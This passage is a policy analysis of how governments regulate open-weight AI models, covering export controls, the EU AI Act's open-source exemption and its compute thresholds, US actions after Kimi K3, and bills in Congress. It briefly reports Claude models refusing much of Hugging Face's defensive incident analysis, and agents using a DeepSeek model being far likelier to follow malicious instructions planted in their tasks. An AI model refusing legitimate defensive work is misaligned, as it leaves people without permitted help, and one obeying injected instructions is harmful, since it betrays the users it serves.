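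The rule would also have made staged release across borders harder than full publication. A developer could have published a very large model's weights without a licence, but would have needed one to give them only to vetted researchers in India, and BIS would normally have refused it.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was rescinding the rule, but it left the text in the regulations for another eighteen months. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) repealed the rule and states that the government never enforced it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the control category for model weights was removed on 19 November 2026, although a few of the rule's provisions on chips survive.

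### Where export controls can still work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, "but only at the right chokepoints". Chips are an obvious candidate because they are scarce and nobody can copy them. The November 2026 rule requires exporters to have a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre that they know will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China. Such controls may slow the training of the next Chinese model or make it harder to host. They can't affect copies people already have, and they hinder harmless work as well as dangerous work.

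Controlling downloads would be much more disruptive. Just Security observes that developers would have to check who their users are, which would destroy the core of open access. A student or a small charity would have to prove who they are to get a file that another recipient could pass on without any check.

Foreign releases weaken even a control that works as intended. Lawfare reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's hosted models, and that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day. Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, so the order did not cause the release. But foreign customers who had lost access to Anthropic's models could download GLM-5.2, a less capable Chinese model.

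### Hosting sites, buyers and cloud companies

A government could require hosting sites to screen uploads or remove a model after an official notice. Hugging Face is an American company, so it is subject to American law. Removal would make a model harder to find and stop most casual users, but a determined user could still get it from a foreign site or through BitTorrent. Screening every modified version of a model would also be expensive, and a small site might refuse uploads from people it didn't know.

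A procurement ban is easier to enforce because it binds only the government and perhaps its suppliers. Its scope should depend on what officials are worried about. If they fear that data will reach a foreign company, they can ban that company's app and hosted service but let agencies run the model on their own computers, which need not send the company any data. If they fear hidden flaws in the model, the ban has to cover the weights and everything derived from them. Agencies would then need to know which model each product they buy uses, and suppliers may not tell them.

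Limits on commercial hosting would affect far more people. Hosts can watch for abuse and block it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) urges governments to abandon export controls that don't achieve their aims and to pay more attention to the companies that provide access. Those companies could do more, since none of the ones hosting GLM-5.3 refused the researchers who used it to attack Firefox.

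Requiring hosting companies to watch for abuse would preserve access for most customers, who would lose it under a ban on hosting. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares Chinese developers to the telecoms company Huawei because the developers give their weights away and sell services around them. A government worried mainly about dependence on these developers could restrict their paid services and still let other companies host the same weights.

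Laws against particular uses apply whichever model the offender chose. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. In February 2025 the British government announced plans to criminalise even the possession of AI tools designed to make sexual images of children. Such a law applies even to a copy on a private computer and barely affects legitimate users. But the police still have to find the copy, and punishment comes too late to prevent a harm such as a pandemic.

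### Could a government enforce a ban?

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The first difficulty is deciding what the ban would cover. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, raises three cases that would test an American ban on Chinese models: an American company running one on its own servers, a version that an American start-up has improved, and a derivative hosted in Europe. Companies could avoid a ban that excludes derivatives by making small changes to a model, but a ban that includes them would cover the many American models adapted from Chinese ones.

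Existing US powers may not be enough to ban the use of published weights. SiliconANGLE reports that the Commerce Department considered adding Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, and says this would effectively ban American companies from using their models without a licence. But the list mainly restricts what people may send to a listed company. It doesn't clearly forbid downloading a file that the company has already made public, so a ban on use would probably need a different legal basis.

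Enforcement would work better on large models than on small ones. It could stop most businesses from using the largest models, because few companies own the equipment to run them, and those companies have much to lose. It would do little about small models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

A national ban also leaves the rest of the world free to use the model. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers ask what a ban would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on. Lawfare reports that two days after the American order of June 2026, Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own open model built on Qwen. An American ban would not bind the city, but it could make American companies reluctant to host or support its model.

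### Are weights speech?

The US Constitution's First Amendment protects speech, and courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission before someone publishes. Software developers challenged export controls on encryption on these grounds in the 1990s. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was protected expression and that the export licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The court later withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but they never ruled because the government relaxed its controls. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

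*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) was less favourable to publishers. The court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It reasoned that the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed, and courts apply a less demanding test to such rules.

Weights resemble source code in that researchers exchange, study and learn from them, and a licensing rule would stop people from publishing information. In other ways they are closer to object code, which the *Bernstein* panel left out of its ruling. No person wrote the individual numbers or can read them as an argument, and most people download them to make a computer do something. A court that followed *Corley* would be more likely to uphold a restriction on models that can carry out cyberattacks than one on models that repeat a foreign government's political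 views.

According to Harvard Law Review, the export law exemption for public material broadly serves the free flow of information, and a separate limit on sanctions bars controls on "informational materials". One company suing over the June 2026 order has argued that this limit covers an AI model.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme anyway. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court case about film censorship, indicates what courts expect of such schemes. The official must decide quickly, and the government must go to court and prove its case to block publication. For weights, "quickly" would probably have to mean weeks, since rivals may overtake a model within months. Such a deadline would protect developers from indefinite delay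 but would require the government to have testers and thresholds ready in advance.

### Public support and its conditions

Governments can also use public money to support open models. Switzerland let the Apertus team train on public supercomputers. In the United States, the National Science Foundation began a pilot in 2024 that gives researchers access to computing, data and models. Grants can pay for the staff and data needed to build models for neglected languages, and agencies can favour software that lets them switch models or hosts. These measures compel no one, so they avoid most of the free-speech problem, but taxpayers bear the cost and officials have to choose whom to support.

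A legal safe harbour costs less public money. It protects people from certain lawsuits or penalties if they follow set rules. One version would protect outside researchers who look for flaws in a model and report them responsibly. Another would protect developers who complete approved tests before publishing a model. Protecting developers is riskier, because a developer could pass an outdated test and then escape responsibility for a danger the test missed.

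Governments can attach conditions on energy or location to their support, as they have already done for data centres. Illinois made a 2019 tax exemption conditional on a data centre becoming carbon neutral or earning a green-building certificate. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI data centres to companies that would obtain enough new clean power to run them. President Trump revoked the order that July. Neither measure required anyone to publish weights.

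A government could offer computing time to developers who agree to publish their weights and their energy and water use. If it owns the computer, it can also choose a site with spare grid capacity and measure the electricity use itself. These conditions would cover training and any inference on the public computer, but not use by people who later download the model and run it elsewhere, which may account for most of the model's energy use.

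## What does the EU require of open models, and what does it exempt?

The European Union lets developers publish weights without asking permission. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, even free of charge. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but for models released before that date, developers have until August 2027 to comply. A developer that uploads a model to a site such as Hugging Face is responsible for meeting these duties, even if the developer is in China or the United States.

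The Act defines a general-purpose model only broadly, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a practical test. A model qualifies if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model with about a billion parameters typically reaches that threshold. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the rules even at 10^24 operations, because it can perform only one task. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

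*Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists the EU's requirements and marks those from which open-source models are exempt. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models.

| Duty | Most general-purpose models | Qualifying open models | Systemic-risk models, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
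| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the developer is elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk testing and reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

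### Which licences qualify, and what counts as payment

To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, a description of the model's architecture and information on how to use it. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and pass on the model. These conditions require less disclosure than the Open Source Initiative's definition, which also requires the training code and detailed information about the training data.

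According to the European Commission, a licence does not qualify for the Act's open-source exemptions if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires large users to obtain a further licence. Kimi K3's licence requires big hosting companies to negotiate with Moonshot, so K3 almost certainly does not qualify. Grok 2's restrictions on commercial use would disqualify it too. A developer may still require credit or forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, provided the ban is proportionate. The Open Source Initiative does not allow restrictions on fields of use, so a licence with such a ban could satisfy the Act and still not be open source in the usual sense.

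The developer also may not make money from access to the model. The Commission says this includes charging a fee, requiring a support contract, offering the model only on the developer's own website alongside paid advertisements, or collecting users' personal data, unless the developer needs that data purely for security. Optional paid services are allowed. Alibaba, for example, can sell hosting for a Qwen model and keep the exemption, as long as people can download and use the same model freely.

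Freshfields, another law firm, calls these conditions "stringent", and some publishers may not realise that they do not meet them. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched more than four million descriptions of models, datasets and applications on Hugging Face and found only 1,394 (0.033 percent) that mentioned the Act in a relevant way. In most of those, the publisher briefly claimed compliance or passed responsibility to someone else.

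This does not show that many developers are breaking the law, because many of the uploads are probably too small or too lightly modified for any duties to apply, and a developer can comply without naming the Act. But Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that some publishers believe uploading a model to Hugging Face is enough to qualify for the exemption. About a third of the models had no description page at all, so it is doubtful that their publishers had supplied the required information on use.

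### Why lawmakers made the exemption

The Act's preamble gives two reasons for the exemption. Open models can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth, and publishing the weights, architecture and usage instructions already makes a model fairly transparent. But the weights don't reveal what the developer trained the model on or whether it respected copyright, so the developer still has to provide a copyright policy and a summary of the training content.

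Some critics think the rules are too demanding. Meta, which was then publishing its Llama models, refused in July 2025 to sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply (PPC Land). A company that does not sign must prove compliance another way and can expect more questions from the Commission. The rules may also have led one developer to drop older models. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues quote a notice saying that Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 had been retired partly "to get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the Act.

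Others think the exemption is too broad, especially on energy. It also frees developers from preparing documents that other companies may need. Someone who builds a medical product on an exempt model can inspect the weights, but the Act gives them no right to the fuller documentation that a closed-weight developer would have to supply.

### When the exemption ends

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that figure or of learning that it will, which may be before training starts. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that open-source models are not exempt from any of these duties.

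A developer can argue that its model does not belong in the category, but it has the burden of proof and must comply while the Commission decides. The developer cannot rely on the model's safeguards to make this argument, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk rather than evidence that there is none. This is sensible for open-weight models, since users can remove the safeguards.

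A better argument is that the model is well behind the frontier. The Act reserves the systemic-risk category for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and the Commission expects that level to rise. An open model could therefore escape the duties once newer models overtake it, even though it is no safer than before. The Commission can also add a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations to the category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

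### Three worked cases

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. Training an ordinary language model with 8 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes roughly 10^24 operations, ten times the figure for a general-purpose model and a tenth of the figure for systemic risk. If the developer publishes the model under Apache 2.0 with the required information, it must produce only the copyright policy and the training summary. If the licence forbids commercial use, the developer must also produce both sets of documentation and, if it is outside the EU, appoint a representative there.

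Kimi K3.1 Pro was probably trained with more than 10^25 operations. With 104 billion active parameters, it would reach that total after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot made it by continuing to train K3, and the Commission treats further work by the same developer as part of one model, so both rounds of training count, though failed experiments do not. If the total exceeds 10^25, Moonshot would have all the duties in the table's last column, even under a fully open licence.

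By the same rule, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with 6 billion active parameters, would need about 280 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. Yet it scores not far below K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis's ranking, so the threshold could put two models of fairly similar measured ability under very different rules unless the Commission steps in. Developers near the threshold also have some leeway, because the Commission accepts estimates with a 30 percent margin of error.

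The third case is a company that downloads the 8-billion-parameter model and trains it further. The Commission treats the company as the provider of a new model only if the change is significant, and suggests testing this by whether the further training uses more than a third of the original training compute. For this model, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^23 operations. A company that fine-tunes the model on legal documents with 10^22 operations is far below the threshold. One that uses 4 × 10^23 becomes a provider, but it has to document only its own changes, and it can claim the open-source exemption if it publishes the resulting model on qualifying terms.

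If the company does not know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it, the limit for a model without systemic risk falls to a third of 10^23 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^22. A company that used 5 × 10^22 operations would become a provider only because it lacked the original model's compute figure. An exempt developer does not have to document that figure, so the exemption can move some of the burden to the companies that build on its model.

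The one-third test also usually does not cover the modification that worries governments most, removing a model's safeguards, because this tends to take a tiny fraction of the original compute. Removing them could still change the systemic risk significantly, which is the Commission's underlying criterion, so officials might treat the person who did it as a provider anyway. The Commission says that few modifications now reach the one-third threshold.

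### Who has to report energy use?

The technical documentation for regulators must cover the items in the Act's Annex XI, including the model's known or estimated energy consumption. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's official online text, exempts qualifying open models from all of this documentation, and the guidelines interpret the exemption the same way. Providers of these models therefore don't have to report energy consumption to anyone unless the model has systemic risk. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues still described the exemption this way in November 2026.

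Even where the duty applies, the public does not see the documentation. Developers give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities. The separate documentation for companies that build on a model does not have to include energy use.

The exemption depends on the licence, which does not affect how much electricity training uses. The provider of a mid-sized model must supply an energy figure if the licence charges large companies, but not if the same model is released under Apache 2.0. The lawmakers' argument about transparency does not justify this difference. Weights reveal no more about the electricity used in training than about copyright, so the reason for keeping the copyright duty would also support keeping the energy duty.

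Few developers voluntarily report their models' energy use or emissions. *Misinformation by Omission* (2025) found that the share of notable models with directly reported figures peaked at 10 percent in 2022. Some open developers report much more. Examples include the Allen Institute's disclosures and *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026).

The duty to report energy use may be weak even for the models it covers. The Code of Practice excuses developers from reporting it in some cases when they lack the data. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that this contradicts the Act (Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). The Act's own rules support his argument. *Energy and resource efficiency*, from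 the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that a developer who does not know a model's energy consumption can base the figure on the computing resources used, which makes missing measurements a weak reason for giving no figure.

The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in February 2026. The Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* reports that the Commission had told Lagodinsky it could only judge the Code as a whole and could not amend it. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* later listed the inquiry as still open.

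It is also uncertain whether the energy figure has to include inference. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024) found that the Act did not address inference and proposed a reading that would include it. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) describes the duty as covering both training and operation. With open weights, neither the developer nor a company running a copy of the model can easily supply the whole figure. The developer cannot meter copies on other people's machines, and the company may be unable to find out how much energy training took, as *VERA* (2026) points out.

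The EU has not yet given developers an official method for measuring any of this. In November 2024, officials planned secondary legislation on AI's environmental impact (Kroet, 2024, *EU Commission aims to regulate environmental impact of AI through delegated act*). In April and May 2026, the Commission was still consulting on how to measure energy use and on a possible energy label. MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* reports that the Act gives the Commission no legal basis for such a label. The Commission's first progress report on energy standards is not due until August 2028 (White & Case, *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act*). It could recommend binding measures.

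### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information, evaluate models and order developers to reduce risks or recall a model. It can fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff at the time, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

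The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published a training summary, had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. The Commission did not name the companies, but some may well publish weights, because copyright and training summaries are the duties that still apply to open models.

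Some developers of the most advanced models also received questions about security, including how they prevent model theft and monitor use after release. These questions suit closed-weight models better, because there is no need to steal weights that are already public, and developers cannot monitor how people use downloaded copies.

The Commission does not appear to have publicly taken action against a named open-weight model. In November it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leading models are closed, about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A Commission spokesman had said in September that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall could make the developer of an open-weight model take down its own files, but it could not retrieve copies others have downloaded. A fine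 could also be hard to collect from a foreign developer with no business in the EU, and an exempt developer does not need a representative there.

The AI Omnibus, the main set of amendments in 2026, left the open-source exemption in place. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that the amendments postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. From 2 December 2026, they also ban AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent. The ban is based on what a system produces rather than on a compute threshold, so it can apply to image models too small to reach one.

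## Why does the United States promote open weights and also consider restricting them?

The United States has no counterpart to the EU's AI Act. Its policy on open weights comes from executive orders, trade rules and officials' statements, and much of it depends on a model's country of origin. The Trump administration encourages American companies to publish weights because it wants other countries to build on American technology. It has also threatened to punish Chinese companies, whose open-weight models are more capable than American ones and compete with closed-weight models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

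### The Action Plan and the June order

The White House set out its support for open models in *Winning the Race*, the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. It argued that start-ups can use them without depending on one supplier, and that many businesses and agencies have sensitive data they cannot send to a closed-model company. It also said open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become the standard in business and research around the world. The plan left developers to decide whether to release their models openly.

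The plan offered modest practical help. It proposed improving the market for computing time so that start-ups and universities would not need long contracts. It also backed the existing research computing pilot and asked NTIA to promote open models among small and medium-sized businesses. It did not pay anyone to train a frontier open-weight model. A year later, the White House left open-weight AI off its list of 15 technologies critical to national security (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). The omission does not restrict anyone, but it fits poorly with the plan's claim about the geostrategic value of open models.

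In early June 2026, President Trump signed an order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). It set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Lawfare reports that the government can get access to a model up to 30 days before release, and that the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

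The reviews have become less voluntary in practice. Later that month, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's hosted models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the administration's current approach a de facto licensing system, and report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

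American open-weight models appear to be outside the US review of frontier models. Hess (2026) reported the exemption on 5 August in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, adding that the White House had no plans to publish the review framework. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

Without the framework, outsiders can only infer why the exemption exists. One possible reason is that a 30-day review would be hard to reconcile with a plan that lets developers decide whether to publish. Another is that officials wanted to examine the greatest dangers first, since American open-weight models are less capable than the leading closed-weight ones.

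But the exemption covers open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. If two models are equally capable, early access is more useful for the one whose weights will be published, because only a closed-weight developer can fix a problem for every user after release. A much weaker model may not need a review, but that is a reason to exempt weak models whether their weights are open or closed.

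### Kimi K3 in Washington

Officials were already worried about Chinese developers before Moonshot released Kimi K3. In April 2026 the White House science office promised to help American companies share information about "distillation", the training of one model on another's answers, and to detect it (Bloomberg Law, *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals*, 2026). By June, a panel of several agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

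Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. Independent testers ranked it second or third in the world overall, and American technology shares fell. On 22 July the White House accused Moonshot of improperly using Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable model to build K3, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026).

*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes the two main statements. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, wrote that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale, and called such covert copying "unacceptable". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table." Uren thought some listings seemed certain. But an administration official described talks about listing Moonshot as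 preliminary, according to Schwartz in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*. The Commerce Department had nevertheless opened a formal investigation into whether Chinese companies were getting advanced American chips.

Both accusations met with doubt. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the White House about Moonshot (Stan (2026), in *White House*). Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, did not think distillation could explain K3's performance, and Lambert, who tracks open models, thinks distillation's importance is overstated. Ball's view carries some weight because his employer sells models that Chinese companies are accused of copying. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the charge and argued that developers in both countries commonly use distillation, according to a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research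 centre (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*).

The accusations concern how Moonshot made K3, and they would be just as serious if it had kept the weights private. Publishing the weights does affect the commercial damage. If Moonshot were the only seller, sanctions on it could keep K3 from most American customers, but once the weights are public, American hosts can sell the same model.

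The statements did not stop the release. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) reports that the United States had not enacted a blanket ban on Chinese open-weight models by 28 July.

The government later restricted chip access instead. Its licensing rule for foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies took effect on 19 November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. Z.ai has missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. One source blamed this partly on American companies' improving defences against distillation, and thought the chip rule could delay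 the launch until 2027.

These accounts are anonymous, and Z.ai still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, four days after the rule took effect. But the accounts suggest that chip controls could lengthen the capability lag without restricting weights. If each major Moonshot release matches closed-weight models that are four months old, Moonshot's best public model would be ten months behind just before the next release on a six-month schedule, and sixteen months behind on a twelve-month schedule. Other developers would fill some of the gap, although the rule also affects the Chinese ones among them.

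### The companies' positions and interests

On 24 July, 32 companies and industry organisations published a joint statement, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", asking policymakers to support open weights and avoid premature restrictions. Some signatories compete with one another, and their interests differ.

| Party | Position | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Signed | Sells chips to anyone who trains or runs models, and publishes its own |
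| Microsoft | Signed | Sells open and closed models through its cloud |
| Meta | Signed | Publishes some of its weights and keeps others |
| OpenAI | Signed | Sells closed-weight models, but published gpt-oss |
| Dell, Cisco | Signed | Sell equipment to companies that run their own models |
| Hugging Face | Signed | Hosts open models |
| Y Combinator | Signed | Invests in start-ups, which benefit from cheap models |
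| Nearly 200 start-ups | Oppose broad restrictions | Buy or adapt cheap models |
| Anthropic | Did not sign, but opposes a blanket ban | Sells closed-weight models that compete with Chinese ones |

Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), a Chinese state media report, summarises the signatories' case. They argue that open weights increase competition and let customers control their own data, and warn that relying on a few closed models could create single points of failure. They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control and altered versions are hard to trace, but argue that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers. They want the government to use targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful copying by distillation, but leave ordinary distillation alone.

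The best example supporting the defence argument came that same month, when Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models. It first tried Claude models, which refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish analysing an attack from launching one. It then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The case shows that defenders sometimes need a model that does not refuse such work. A closed-weight developer could meet part of that need by giving verified defenders a version with fewer safeguards, but Hugging Face also wanted to keep its data in-house.

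Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). He wants tighter export controls on chips, measures against industrial-scale distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed.

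The same test would still be harder for open-weight models to pass. A closed-weight developer can pass by showing that its safeguards work, whereas a sensible tester would assume that users will remove an open-weight model's safeguards. The rule could therefore prevent developers from publishing the weights of frontier models without formally banning it. All three of Amodei's measures would also help Anthropic against Chinese rivals. That doesn't make them wrong, but lawmakers should look for support from people who don't sell closed models.

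Some safety advocates think Anthropic wants too little regulation. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a draft bill the company circulated to lawmakers could make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim also argues that the bill favours Anthropic's business over the company's stated concerns.

### The case for restrictions

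Uren cites an Axios source "close to the Trump administration" who said that leading AI labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. The source did not name the labs, and the companies that want a ban have not said so publicly. A cheap, capable model that anyone can host threatens the labs' revenue, and Uren expected the administration to act partly to protect investment in American frontier models.

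Others favour restrictions for safety reasons, as in the Tech Policy Press call for mandatory reviews backed by a ban. Uren opposes an outright ban on foreign open-weight models but expects them to be capable soon of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performs about as well at hacking as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected users. This strengthens the case for restrictions, since it makes little sense to control access to one model closely and ignore the other.

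There is also evidence that Chinese models are easier to turn against their users. In an official American evaluation cited by TechRepublic, AI agents using the most secure DeepSeek model tested were 12 times as likely as agents using American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. This weakness probably comes from DeepSeek's training rather than from the release of its weights, so it is a stronger reason to choose models carefully for sensitive work than to ban the release of weights.

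### Proposals from outside the industry

Brookings' commentary *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) opposes both a ban on Chinese open-weight models and domestic rules that penalise open weights. It argues that a ban would invite retaliation and weaken American companies' incentive to innovate. It compares a ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices and less choice at home while Chinese makers gained ground abroad.

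The comparison with cars fits the effect on competition better than it fits enforcement, since customs officers can stop a car at a port but can't stop a file. Brookings also finds little or no evidence for the alleged national security threats. The DeepSeek evaluation is some evidence of risk, though it doesn't show that anyone weakened the models on purpose.

The Manhattan Institute, another think tank, wants the government to offer American developers antitrust protection in exchange for open-weight releases. The leading labs are asking Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would let them cooperate against security threats and distillation without breaking competition law. The institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes that labs using this protection be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model passes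 an independent risk evaluation. The institute thinks developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are too irregular to plan around.

This would be voluntary and would put the safety check before the release, when it can still prevent harm. But a lab would accept only if the legal protection were worth more than the sales it would lose to companies hosting its published models. A lab could also meet the schedule by releasing models too weak to matter, so someone would have to define "capable" and keep the definition up to date. Competition authorities would have to make sure that labs cooperating on security did not also coordinate prices or release dates.

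Neither think tank sells AI models, though both depend on donors. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) also wants America to compete, by making safer open-weight models a national priority. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models because they lower AI costs in many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Cheaper models would also cut costs for software companies that build on them.

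### The three bills in Congress

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. What happens before publication matters most for open weights.

| Measure | Status | Before release | Likely effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
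| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | Developer publishes a report | Publication goes ahead unless the government intervenes |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Government approves the model | No publication without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators test the model | Government can block publication |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Developer assesses risk and adds safeguards | Developer also considers altered copies |
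| California SB 53 | In force | Developer publishes a report | Publication allowed |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | Publication allowed |

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, the day before the joint statement (the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). The July version, described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), has no exemption for open weights. It would require every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks no later than its release. The largest developers, roughly five companies according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, would also have to pay a licensed outside organisation to assess continuously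 whether they are controlling catastrophic risk.

The compute threshold could miss the strongest open-weight models. By the usual rule of thumb, Kimi K3.1 Pro would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. The rule is crude for a model trained with so much reinforcement learning, but K3.1 Pro may well fall below the threshold. The July bill would let the regulator raise the threshold but does not provide for lowering it.

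The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's release if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. These limits protect developers from indefinite delay. But if an order lapsed by mistake, people could make permanent copies of an open-weight model within a day, whereas the government could suspend a closed-weight model again.

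The baseline for marginal risk also matters. FRONTIER counts a model's help with weapons only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available". If help from an older open-weight model counts as publicly available, the law would stop counting that help in later models after the first dangerous release. Congress could avoid this by copying the wording of California's SB 53, which excludes only information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model.

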